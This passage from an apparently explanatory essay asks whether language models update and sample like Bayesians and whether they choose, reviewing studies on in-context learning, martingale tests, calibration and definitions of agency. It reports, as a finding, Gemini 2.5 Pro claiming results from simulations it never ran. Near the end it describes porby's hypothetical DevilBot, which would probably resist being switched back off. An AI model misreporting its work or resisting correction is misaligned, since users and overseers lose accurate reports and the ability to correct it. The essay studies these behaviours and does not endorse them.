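| Multiplying by a constant, or an arbitrary code | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Swapping numbers in pairs, or an arbitrary code | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Swapping in pairs, or cycling in threes | 0.077 | 0.076 |

To recognise swaps, the network only has to detect that if 4 led to 9, then 9 leads back to 4, whatever the symbols are called. Rotations require arithmetic, and when the symbols' meanings changed, even a transformer with 316 million weights had an error of 1.17 bits on rotations. The error fell to 0.009 bits when the meanings stayed fixed throughout training, so the strangeness of the symbols was not the cause. One network learned to use the header to translate symbols into numbers with 100% accuracy, but another that had to translate and then add reached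 only 18.6%, where guessing would give 6.25%.

The networks failed to learn rules of the form "multiply by a, then add b" even with ordinary numbers. The error was about 1.1 bits, and a network nine times larger did no better. Dalal and colleagues do not claim that such rules are unlearnable. In one run, a network made no progress on rotations for 80,000 steps before it suddenly succeeded, and the experiments on the harder rules did not use the measures that sped this up. Ordinary training found a good approximation to the Bayesian predictor for some of these tasks but not for others. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* reports that in regression experiments from 2024, a transformer's match to the Bayesian answer worsened as the number of dimensions and task clusters grew.

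### Beyond the training tasks

The wind tunnels supply unlimited new codes and probabilities, but real training data are finite, so a network meets only some of the tasks that people may later give it. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this with linear tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a list of eight coefficients w, and each example gives an input x and an output y, the sum of x's entries weighted by w, plus noise with variance σ². They drew a fixed set of M tasks from a normal distribution and trained transformers on unlimited new examples of those tasks only.

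Two Bayesian answers are possible. The first takes the M training tasks as the only possibilities. It gives each training task wᵢ a weight according to how well it fits the examples so far, and averages:

w_discrete = Σ wᵢ × exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that task i makes on the examples. Raventós and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. No predictor can have a lower loss on the training tasks. The second answer takes the whole normal distribution as its prior and is ridge regression:

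w_ridge = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X holds the inputs, y the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This is the best predictor for new tasks from the same normal distribution.

A case with a single coefficient shows the difference. Suppose the training tasks are w = 1 and w = 3, σ² is 0.25, and the examples (1, 1.5) and (2, 3) come from a new task, w = 1.5. The squared errors total 1.25 for the first training task and 11.25 for the second. The discrete estimator therefore puts practically all its weight on w = 1, and more examples would never bring it to 1.5. Ridge regression gives 7.5 / 5.25, or about 1.43, and gets closer to 1.5 with every further example.

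With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the discrete estimator and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved away from it towards ridge regression. The effect of adding training data without adding tasks depended on whether the number of tasks was above or below a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 (16,384 and 32,768). Below the threshold, the extra data generally brought the network closer to the discrete estimator, as one would expect. Above it, the extra data brought the network closer to ridge regression, which was the most surprising result. In the standard run, a network with 2^15 tasks was trained on each one about 4,000 times and still behaved as if they were a sample from a wider distribution.

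This made the transformer less accurate on the training tasks, where the discrete estimator has a lower loss. To test whether the networks had not trained for long enough, Raventós and colleagues gave a smaller transformer, whose threshold is lower, four times as many steps, and its threshold did not change. The transformer also did better on new tasks than a discrete estimator with the best possible amount of blur around each training task, so it was not just remembering those tasks in a blurred form. A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, and giving a small network more capacity raised it, as one would expect if many tasks are hard for a network to memorise.

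The paper's title calls this "non-Bayesian", but ridge regression is also Bayesian, under a different prior. The networks also output a single number, so the experiment tests only the mean of their predictions, not whether their uncertainty is right.

### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same two kinds of behaviour in three settings: linear regression, classification, and drawing balls from urns. In the urn task, a "memorizing predictor" infers which training urn the balls come from. A "generalizing predictor" allows for any mixture of colours and uses Laplace's rule extended to several colours. With an intermediate number of training urns, a network first behaves like the generalizing predictor, then like the memorizing one after more training.

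Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch by treating training as a kind of Bayesian inference over the two predictors. The memorising predictor has the lower training loss, an advantage that grows during training. It is also more complex, because it has to store every task, and they assume that training favours simple solutions. The network's output is then an average of the two predictions, weighted according to how the memorising predictor's accumulated advantage in loss compares with the penalty for its extra complexity.

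In a simplified example with invented figures, memorising saves 0.001 units of loss per sequence but carries a complexity penalty of 1,000 units, so the savings offset the penalty after a million sequences. Doubling the number of tasks might double the penalty and halve the saving per sequence, in which case it would take four million. The full model also predicts that the time before memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks, and the experiments support this.

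The model has three free parameters and needs no access to the transformers' weights. Once fitted, it closely predicts their outputs, even under conditions not used in the fitting. It takes the two predictors as given, so it explains the choice between them but not how a network learns either one. It also casts some doubt on the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. If the time to memorise keeps growing with the number of tasks, a network above the threshold might still switch to memorising after far more training than anyone has tried, provided it has the capacity. Longer runs by Raventós and colleagues are evidence against this, but no finite run can rule it out.

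### Bayesian with respect to which prior?

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split a network's error into a part that better training could remove and a part that it could not. Let f be the unknown function behind a prompt, D the examples and x the new input. For a network M, and a Bayesian predictor M_Bayes that gives the posterior mean of f(x), the expected squared error is

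E[(f(x) − M)²] = E[(M − M_Bayes)²] + E[Var(f(x) | D)]

The full version averages both terms over prompts with different numbers of examples. The first term is the Bayes gap, the squared distance between the network's answer and the Bayesian answer. The second is the posterior variance, the uncertainty that the examples leave even for a perfect predictor. If f(x) is equally likely to be 2 or 4, the Bayesian answer is 3 and the posterior variance is 1. A network that answers 3.5 has an expected squared error of 1.25, of which 0.25 is the Bayes gap. More examples in the prompt tend to reduce the posterior variance. Training doesn't change that variance, so it can lower the error only by reducing the gap.

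Despite the paper's title, the equation does not show that any network is Bayesian. It holds for every predictor, including one that always answers 7. The substantial result is an upper bound on the gap for a simplified transformer that gives all examples equal attention. Up to logarithmic factors the bound is

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

where N is the number of training prompts, p their length, m the number of features the network can learn, d the dimension of one example, and α a measure of how smoothly the Bayesian answer varies. More features let the network copy the Bayesian answer more closely but need more data to train. In experiments with a standard transformer, the measured gap did shrink as N or p grew.

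The proof assumes every training prompt has a freshly drawn function, so it does not cover the repeated tasks Raventós and colleagues used. With repeated tasks, the size of the gap depends on which Bayesian estimator the network is compared with. A network trained on more tasks than their threshold is very close to ridge regression, but further from the discrete estimator than it could be. When the training prior has only a few components, the network does seem to adopt that prior. *Universal priors* (2026) compared a transformer with the exact Bayesian answer for priors of 2, 5 and 10 components, and found the difference small relative to the exact answer's own error.

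Calling a network Bayesian without specifying the prior is not very informative. Any consistent set of probabilities for texts is Bayesian under some prior, if only a trivial one that puts all its weight on a single source with those probabilities. In the laboratory, researchers can calculate two natural candidates for the prior. For ordinary text, they have neither a list of the tasks in the training data nor the distribution those tasks came from, and Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear even how to divide such data into tasks. To test whether a large language model is Bayesian, researchers therefore need properties that a Bayesian's predictions must have under any prior.

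## Whether large language models update and sample as Bayesians

### Two tests that do not require the prior

One test uses exchangeability, the condition in de Finetti's theorem. If a Bayesian treats a list of coin flips or patients' results as independent draws from one fixed but unknown source, the order of the list doesn't affect their predictions, whatever their prior. A researcher can therefore shuffle the list in a prompt and check whether the model's predictions change.

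The martingale property concerns observations that have not arrived yet. The reader's probability for the next observation must equal the probability for any later one:

P(observation n+1 = z | first n observations) = P(observation n+k = z | first n observations)

The model's present belief must equal its expected future belief under its own predictions. To estimate that expectation, an experimenter lets the model generate the intervening observations, records its prediction for the one that follows, and averages these predictions over many rollouts.

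Under Laplace's rule, the average of the possible next estimates equals the current estimate. After two heads and one tail, the rule gives heads a probability of 3/5. This rises to 4/6 if the next flip is heads and falls to 3/6 if it is tails, so the average is 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5. If a program moved from 0.6 to 0.8 after heads and to 0.5 after tails, the average would be 0.68. Its estimate would tend to rise as it generated flips, although those flips contain no information about the coin.

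Every exchangeable predictor has the martingale property, but some exact Bayesian predictors do not. After 0101, for example, the alternating-or-coin predictor gives 0 a probability of 17/18 for the next symbol and 1/18 for the one after. It lacks the property because it does not treat the symbols as independent draws. A language model that lacks the property may be updating badly, or it may be giving some weight to sources in which order matters, which are common in ordinary text.

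### Coin flips, bell curves and patients

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied the martingale test to Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Their motivating example is a clinical trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a company uses a language model to fill in the rest, the forecast for patient 51 should not depend on whether the model fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first. They use the term "introspective hallucinations" for cases where a model's predictions shift on average after it has generated data for itself.

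The experiments used three kinds of artificial data. For each kind, the model continued a list of data many times, and its continuations were compared with the range that a reference Bayesian predictor produces by the same procedure. One statistic tests whether the average value changes along the continuation, and another measures the correlations between generated values.

| Data in the prompt | Items given | Items generated | Result |
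|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips, heads probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50 | 25 | Most models within the range, GPT-4 outside it for two of the coins |
| The same | 50 | 100 | More frequent deviations |
| Numbers from a normal distribution | 100 | 50 | Clear deviations in every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients with or without a symptom and a disease | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviate |

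GPT-3.5 differed from the reference predictor in other settings with normally distributed numbers. The reference predictor's prior matters little after this many observations. In one of the coin tests, for example, a prior that strongly favoured tails moved the range by only about 0.0001.

Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrinks at the rate a Bayesian's would. A Bayesian's uncertainty about a coin's bias roughly halves when the number of flips quadruples. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few flips. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

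Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The results do rule out exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, at least in the models tested, which all date from 2023 or earlier. Approximate inference is harder to rule out, because small errors build up along a rollout. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each flip, 22% of 25-flip rollouts and 63% of 100-flip rollouts will contain at least one error. Falck and colleagues make this point themselves and kept most rollouts short for that reason. The other two tasks used 40 or 50 items, but each item takes several tokens, which gives errors more chances to build up.

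A model may also handle real evidence better than its own output. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) put flips of a biased coin in the prompt and found that the models' predictions broadly followed Bayes' rule. Most of the deviation came from poor priors, such as an initial lean towards one side. The flips also affected predictions more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did.

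Long lists of coin flips are also unusual text, and *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, a 2025 workshop paper, points out that pretraining only weakly constrains what a model does with unfamiliar prompts. A model that fails on these lists may therefore still be a good Bayesian when inferring who wrote a diary.

### The order of the evidence

In *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) argue that exchangeability is the wrong standard for any single ordering of the data, because transformers normally receive information about position. They propose judging a model by its average performance over random orderings of the same data.

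Under assumptions about how position enters the prediction, they prove that for n coin flips the variation due to order shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, and the average loss per flip approaches the best possible value. The guarantee on loss is fairly loose, because it allows the total extra loss to grow like √(n log n), whereas the extra loss of Laplace's rule grows only like log n.

Their cleanest measurement varies the order of the flips while keeping the numbers of flips and heads fixed. For an OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure service, the variance of the predicted probability was 0.01 after 20 flips and 0.0024 after 200, or standard deviations of about 10 and 5 percentage points. Laplace's rule would give the same prediction for every order.

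Position information is necessary for this effect but does not explain its size. When Chlon and colleagues trained small networks without position information, the effect almost disappeared. With it, the variance was between 10^−8 and 10^−6, a swing of at most 0.1 percentage points. The OpenAI model's swings were at least fifty times larger, so most of its sensitivity probably comes from what it learned about order from ordinary text.

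Another measurement compares the log probability of the last flip with and without knowledge of the flip before it. The average difference fell from 0.74 for sequences of 10 flips to 0.26 for sequences of 50. Some difference is expected, since every flip is evidence about the coin. The experiment used randomly ordered sequences with equal numbers of heads and tails, for which Laplace's rule gives differences of about 0.11 and 0.02. The previous flip therefore affected the model's prediction about seven times as much as it would under Laplace's rule in the short sequences, and about thirteen times as much in the long ones.

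Averaging the predictions over k random orderings shrinks the swing by a factor of √k, so 16 orderings would reduce a swing of 10 percentage points to 2.5. But an ordinary user supplies only one ordering, and the decoder draws from the distribution for that ordering, so even if the average were exactly Bayesian, the output would not be a sample from it.

### Repeated answers to one question

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test in a setting closer to ordinary use. They told instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, one letter per line. They could read the exact probability of each option at every step, so they did not have to estimate it from samples.

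On a commonsense question, Llama's average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The drift was much smaller when the prompt already contained five answers from separate, ordinary runs, which Kim and colleagues call seed answers. They suggest that the model has a coherent belief but does not express it immediately, much as an MCMC random walk must run for a while before its samples are usable.

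A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient, because the property must hold after every possible history and averaging combines those histories. Suppose a model first answers A or B with equal probability and then switches letters with probability 0.8 at each step. Averaged over many rollouts, half the answers at every position are A. But after an A, the model gives A a probability of 0.2 for the next answer and 0.68 for the one after that, while the martingale property requires the two to be equal.

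Kim and colleagues measured the drift after particular histories of up to eight answers, but only for a few of the most likely histories. They also trained the models further to make their early predictions match later ones, which greatly reduced the drift.

The settled probabilities are probably not a belief the model had all along. On the CommonsenseQA question set, Llama chose the right option 78% of the time when asked once. Its most frequent answer in a long sequence was right only 50% of the time without seeds, but 78% of the time with five seeds. The answer it settled on depended heavily on how the experimenters set up the sequence.

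A model could also satisfy the martingale property exactly without having learned anything. For example, a program that guesses A or B at random and then repeats its guess forever satisfies it, because its probability for A starts at 0.5 and moves to 1 or 0, which average 0.5. The program behaves like a Bayesian who is certain that the source always repeats the same letter but has no idea which letter.

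### Posteriors worked out in writing

A researcher can ask a model to state its beliefs as numbers instead of reading its token probabilities. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026), Filbry, Melo and Gal first tested whether such numbers obey the basic rules of probability. If someone gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 and will bet at those prices, an opponent can sell them both bets for a total of 1.10 and never pay out more than 1. Statisticians call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book.

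The researchers asked three models about future events, such as whether a film would reach a given rating. When they put related questions in separate chats, nearly every model broke each rule in more than half the cases. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30. Consistency evidently depends on having the earlier answers in the context.

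The researchers then tested updating with two tasks. In one, the model plays Twenty Questions about an animal, and they compare its beliefs with those that follow from its own judgements about each answer. In the other, ProteinWorld, the model has to identify which of eight fictional protein classes a sample belongs to. The prompt gives the prior, the exact probabilities and the results of up to six experiments, so the correct posterior is known.

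Without written reasoning, all five models in these tests gave probabilities far from the correct posterior after a few experiments. Their final probability for the true answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. The newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, while the weaker ones did no better than guessing.

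With written reasoning, the newer models' posteriors were almost exact in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and the remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. On Twenty Questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. A harder version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the posterior, so calculating it requires a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

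These results are about calculation, but the first premise of the argument is about the distribution the decoder draws from. In the diary example, a reasoning model would write out 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, do the same for the sailor and conclude that each has a probability of 0.5. At almost every step, its next-token distribution would put nearly all the probability on one correct digit. The posterior would appear in the text as a number, but no next-token distribution would be split evenly between gardener and sailor. If a user then asked for the rest of the diary, the calculation would not ensure that half the rollouts read like a gardener's.

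A predictor trained on well-worked solutions should write such calculations, so the results do not count against the premise either. But they show that stating the right distribution and sampling from it are different abilities. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce numbers from a standard normal distribution. The samples improved when the model could see all its earlier draws, but they still did not follow that distribution. In its reasoning, the model correctly wrote that each draw should be independent of the earlier ones.

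### From observations to beliefs to actions

In a game, a player has to infer something hidden and then act on it, and a model can fail at either step. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (May 2026) measured the two steps separately in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The games were repeated two-player matrix games, a form of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players give one-word clues to a secret word that one of them does not know.

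For the first step, the researchers trained linear probes to estimate hidden facts, such as the opponent's strategy, from the network's internal activity just before it picked an action. They call these estimates "internal beliefs", a technical term for the most accurate information a linear probe can extract. The estimates were more accurate than the models' statements in four of five tests. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a weaker kind of probe.

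They then compared changes in these beliefs with Bayes' rule. When an opponent plays an action, the log of the odds between two possible types of opponent should change by

log( P(action | type 1) / P(action | type 2) )

If type 1 plays A with probability 0.8 and type 2 with probability 0.4, seeing A should double the odds of type 1. Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between the actual and correct changes. For internal beliefs, the correlation fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games, and by turn 3 in the poker game and The Chameleon. Correlation ignores the overall size of the changes, so they also fitted a line. In the matrix games, Llama's internal updates were about the right size at first but later became too small.

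The models were also weak at the second step, acting on their estimates. In about 95% of the matrix games, the best response to a model's internal estimate of its opponent's strategy would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama gained only 34.4% of the difference between random and optimal play.

The probe may be extracting a tally of the opponent's past actions that plays little part in the models' choice of action, rather than a belief that the models held and ignored. A linear predictor using only the game history in the prompt estimated the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did, and that estimate is close to a count of past actions. Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the tally affects play by pushing the models' internal activity in the direction the probe had identified. In the matrix games, play moved towards the expected strategy about 70% of the time, compared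 with 50% by chance, so the tally has some influence. The gap in payoffs also appeared with the models' stated beliefs, which involve no probe.

When one of these models has to reply with the letter A or B, the probability it gives B is at most a prediction of which letter comes next in a text of this kind, not an estimate of how the opponent will play.

### What the probabilities are about

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, distinguish three things that a user might want a model's probabilities to mean. Take a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The figures for text in the first row of the table are invented:

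| What the probabilities describe | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Completion: how texts about the coin continue | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Event: how the coin lands | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Response: the best single prediction | 1 | 0 |

Pretraining fits a language model to the completion probabilities. These match the event probabilities only if people report every event faithfully and equally often, which they do not. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

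The response probabilities differ for another reason. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who always predicts heads is right 70% of the time, while someone who predicts heads at random in 70% of cases is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A good answer to "How will the coin land?" is therefore always heads, and if the training texts consist of such answers, a network that predicts them perfectly will give heads a probability of 1.

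That network could still be an exact posterior sampler. Its probabilities would be correct beliefs about what a competent person would answer, but they would not directly describe the coin. So the argument's second premise, that the distribution expresses a belief about what comes next, holds only if "what comes next" means the next piece of text. Reading a model's confidence as a belief about the world requires further assumptions about how the text relates to the world.

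The distinction also affects experiments that infer beliefs from repeated answers. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2024) examined simulated Gibbs sampling, a method psychologists devised to discover people's priors. The experimenter shows the participant some coin flips, asks for the coin's bias, generates new flips using that answer, and repeats the process. If every answer is a random draw from the posterior, the answers eventually follow the prior.

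Cui and Yu found that under some conditions language models instead give nearly the same answer each time, even when the temperature is above zero. That answer may be the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable, which is 0.7 for seven heads in ten flips. If a system always answers this way, the chain's estimate keeps changing until ten flips come up all heads or all tails, and then it stays at 1 or 0. The experimenter would infer a prior on which every coin has two identical sides, which Cui and Yu would call a "false prior".

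The decoder can create a similar illusion. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) points out that how consistently a model answers depends partly on the sampling method. If the network gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the decoder always picks the most probable one, the system will appear certain. Sampling from the unaltered probabilities avoids this, but they may still measure how likely the model is to give each response, not how likely the events are.

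*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) reports a different kind of bias. Models' samples of a quantity tended to fall between what is statistically likely and what is ideal under some system of values. If, hypothetically, people exercise for three hours a week on average and ought to exercise for five, the sample might be closer to four. The shift toward the ideal also occurred for new concepts that appeared only in the prompt, so biased training text about those concepts cannot explain it.

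The shift toward the ideal conflicts with reading the outputs as estimates of how often things happen. It conflicts less clearly with reading them as predictions of text, since people often mix the usual with the desirable when they write about what is normal. The shift also does not show that the model is trying to bring the ideal about. If it were, its outputs would depend on their effects, which these experiments did not vary.

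### What post-training does to calibration

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. The later stages of training can make a model less calibrated. Wagner and Abend note that a model maximizes its reward by giving all its probability to the best response. Developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained distribution. This penalty also has a Bayesian interpretation, discussed with reward training below.

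Kim and colleagues report the average gap between confidence and accuracy for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. TinyMMLU is a small set of exam questions, and AI2-ARC consists of school science questions. In percentage points, the gaps were:

| How the researchers obtained the probabilities | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 24.6 | 12.5 | 10.7 |
| Long sequence of answers, no seeds | 17.6 | 16.2 | 12.7 |
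| Long sequence of answers, five seeds | 12.8 | 12.6 | 19.7 |
| After training for consistency, five seeds | 15.7 | 8.5 | 6.7 |

The direct answers had an average log loss of 5.49 on TinyMMLU, whereas giving each of the four options a probability of 1/4 would score 1.39. The model got 61% of the questions right, so the high loss must come from extreme confidence in some of its wrong answers. A network that minimised log loss on such questions would do no worse on average than equal guessing.

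The table also shows that less drift does not guarantee better calibration. Adding seed answers reduced the drift, but on CommonsenseQA it raised the calibration error from 12.7 to 19.7 points.

Kim and colleagues did not test the base model, so their figures cannot show how much of the error came from post-training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026) attributes a related failure to post-training that targets instruction following. Researchers who simulate opinion surveys with language models often find too little variety in the answers. The paper traces this problem to individual calls of instruction-tuned models, whose raw scores already yield a degenerate distribution before the decoder draws anything. The same models can often describe the right distribution if asked to write it out, and an ordinary program could then draw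 from that description.

Other evidence only partly supports this explanation. In coin-flip tests by Falck and colleagues, the larger GPT-3 model satisfied the martingale property better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. Falck and colleagues suggest instruction tuning may be the reason, but these models also differ in size and training data. Sobotka and colleagues also ran their game experiments on base models and found similar patterns, so weak updating over long interactions does not seem to come from post-training.

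## What separates choosing from sampling

The argument's fourth premise defines choosing as selecting an output for its effects. Keshet and porby use other standards, so writers who agree on how a system works can still disagree on whether it chooses. Four cases help compare the standards. A thermometer displays 22 °C. A human weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain. A chess program searches possible continuations and plays the move with the best prospects. A language model receives the moves of a chess game so far and a request for a strong next move, and writes one.

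### Owning a commitment

Keshet asks what a system needs in order to bear moral responsibility. The argument runs:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent whose actions express commitments.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems lack both intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action.
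5. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality is the philosophical term for being about something, as a thought can be about a dog. It is intrinsic if the thought means something to the thinker, and derived if the meaning comes from other people's interpretation. Keshet's example of the derived kind is a thermometer, whose display is about the temperature only because people read it that way. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made one.

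Self-attributed action means that an agent can treat an act as its own and answer for it. A person who lies to a friend can defend the lie or repudiate it. But when a person hurts someone during an epileptic seizure, the movement doesn't express any commitment.

The forecaster meets this standard, since they can stand by the 70% or admit that it was careless. The thermometer doesn't, and by the same reasoning neither does the chess program, whose scores for positions mean something only to its programmers and users. Keshet puts language models in this group because their training captures statistical regularities in text and nothing connects the tokens to the world. In Keshet's view, models that also take in images or sound still rely mostly on text. Having a model write out its reasoning first makes no difference, because the same mechanism produces the steps.

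Keshet answers four objections:

| Objection | Keshet's reply |
|---|---|
| If treating a system as having beliefs and desires predicts it well, it is an agent (Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance") | The stance is a tool for prediction and does not show that the beliefs mean anything to the system |
| A mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, so the right organisation is enough (functionalism) | Matching inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it, or its outputs its own |
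| Free action does not require indeterminism, only causes that respond to reasons (compatibilism) | True, but statistical correlations govern a language model's behaviour, and it does not recognise reasons |
| Language models produce sophisticated moral arguments | A model may defend keeping promises in one context and breaking them in another, and treats neither as binding |

The replies to Dennett and the functionalists will mostly persuade readers who already share Keshet's view of meaning. Functionalists care about the causal roles of states inside a system as well as its inputs and outputs, so they can agree that matching behaviour is not enough. They disagree with Keshet about whether a state could have the right role throughout and still mean nothing to the system. Keshet relies on John Searle, who argued that manipulating symbols by formal rules is not understanding, and on Stevan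 Harnad, who asked how symbols defined only by other symbols could acquire meaning. Anyone who rejects those arguments has little reason to accept premise 4.

The step from commitment to intrinsic intentionality can also be disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Michael Bratman characterises intentions as attitudes that control conduct, tend to persist without reconsideration and serve as inputs to reasoning about means. Bratman's subject is human planning, but a researcher could look for something that plays this role in a machine without first settling what the machine's states mean to it.

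Experiments are most relevant to the reply to compatibilism. A system that relies on statistical correlations can still respond to reasons. A network trained on chess games might move its king because the opponent threatens mate, and leave it where it is when there is no threat. It would then be responding to a reason to some degree, whether or not the network recognises it as one. Inconsistency about promises is also a matter of degree, and people are sometimes inconsistent about them too.

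### Adapting to consequences

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a system as an agent if different effects of its actions would lead it to change its policy, meaning its rule for picking actions. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit qualifies, because it would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, even if it works as well as a designed valve, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

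Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. The mouse heads left or right but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change heads left.

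The mouse has to be able to learn of the change, for instance through repeated trials. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese just once, the mouse's failure to respond shows nothing about whether it is an agent.

Two further checks show what the mouse adapts for. First, the experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's decision and its position, for example by putting it in a random square whatever it does. If the mouse adapts because of what its decision brings about, it should now stop responding to changes in the cheese's location. Next, the experimenter restores that link but makes getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse should then stop responding to how slippery the ice is, which would show that position mattered to it only as a means of getting the cheese. The cheese matters to the mouse for its own sake, because the mouse responds to it even though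 nothing else depends on it.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds all the decisions and goals in a system, under assumptions that include perfectly optimal play. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds decisions but can also produce false positives.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known it would control a cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues treat the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the trained policy, because its weights no longer change.

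The thermometer on its own also fails. A chess program that reads the rules as a setting passes, because it starts giving pieces away when its user switches it to antichess, a variant in which the player who loses all their pieces wins. A program with a stored list of moves for ordinary chess would fail, even if it had played the same moves before the switch.

If the forecaster's employer scores them by log loss, their best report is their honest belief, a 0.7 chance of rain. The employer might then switch to a penalty equal to the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0. The average penalty would be 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 for reporting 1. A forecaster who responds by announcing certain rain was probably choosing reports for their effects all along, even when every report was an honest belief. So an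 output can express a belief and still be chosen, which is a problem for inferring directly from premise 2 that the system doesn't choose.

A language model's weights are fixed after training, like the thermostat's design, but a prompt can inform it of a change. A capable model should switch to moves that lose pieces when told that the game is antichess. It may favour those moves because of their effect on the game, or because such moves usually follow such a request in text. Telling the model that a random move will replace whatever it writes, and then changing the rules, might help to separate these explanations. If its moves still changed, the prospect of affecting the game could not be the whole explanation. The result would not be conclusive, since a person might also write a sensible move out of habit.

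The answer changes when we include the training process. Pretraining does adapt, because a different scoring rule would produce a different network, but it adapts only to how predictions affect the score. Nobody plays the moves that the network predicts during pretraining, so the rules of chess affect the result only by shaping the games in the training text.

A system built around a predictor may still pursue a goal. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic predicts the reward that each action would bring, and the actor acts on those predictions. Kenton and colleagues model the critic as aiming only for accuracy. They say that treating the critic as the only agent in a diagram leads to the incorrect conclusion that the system is not trying to influence the reward. A language model's decoder also acts on a predictor's output, though the predictions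 concern tokens rather than rewards. Showing that the network only predicts accurately would therefore not settle what the network and decoder do together.

Kenton and colleagues accept that their procedure's result depends on which variables the researcher includes. If the researcher leaves a decision out of the diagram, the procedure may label that decision's effects as decisions. For the chess-playing language model, a researcher could include the token probabilities, the training process or the moves of a simulated player, and the procedure could identify a different agent in each case, or none.

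Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use the same kind of causal model to define the intention behind an act by the reasons for choosing it. They apply the definition to language models and infer intentions from behaviour, without relying on what a model's states mean to the model.

### Preferences that hold under every prompt

Porby's standard, goal agnosticism, rules out preferences about the outside world that hold regardless of the input. If a goal-agnostic system values anything, it values giving the right output for each input.

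In *FAQ*, porby illustrates this with two imaginary programs. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot tries to produce whatever output leads to the worst outcome. A combined system contains both, and a switch determines which one runs. The combined system has no preference about the world that stays the same in both switch positions, so it is goal agnostic in a weak sense. But if someone switches it to DevilBot, DevilBot probably won't let them switch it back.

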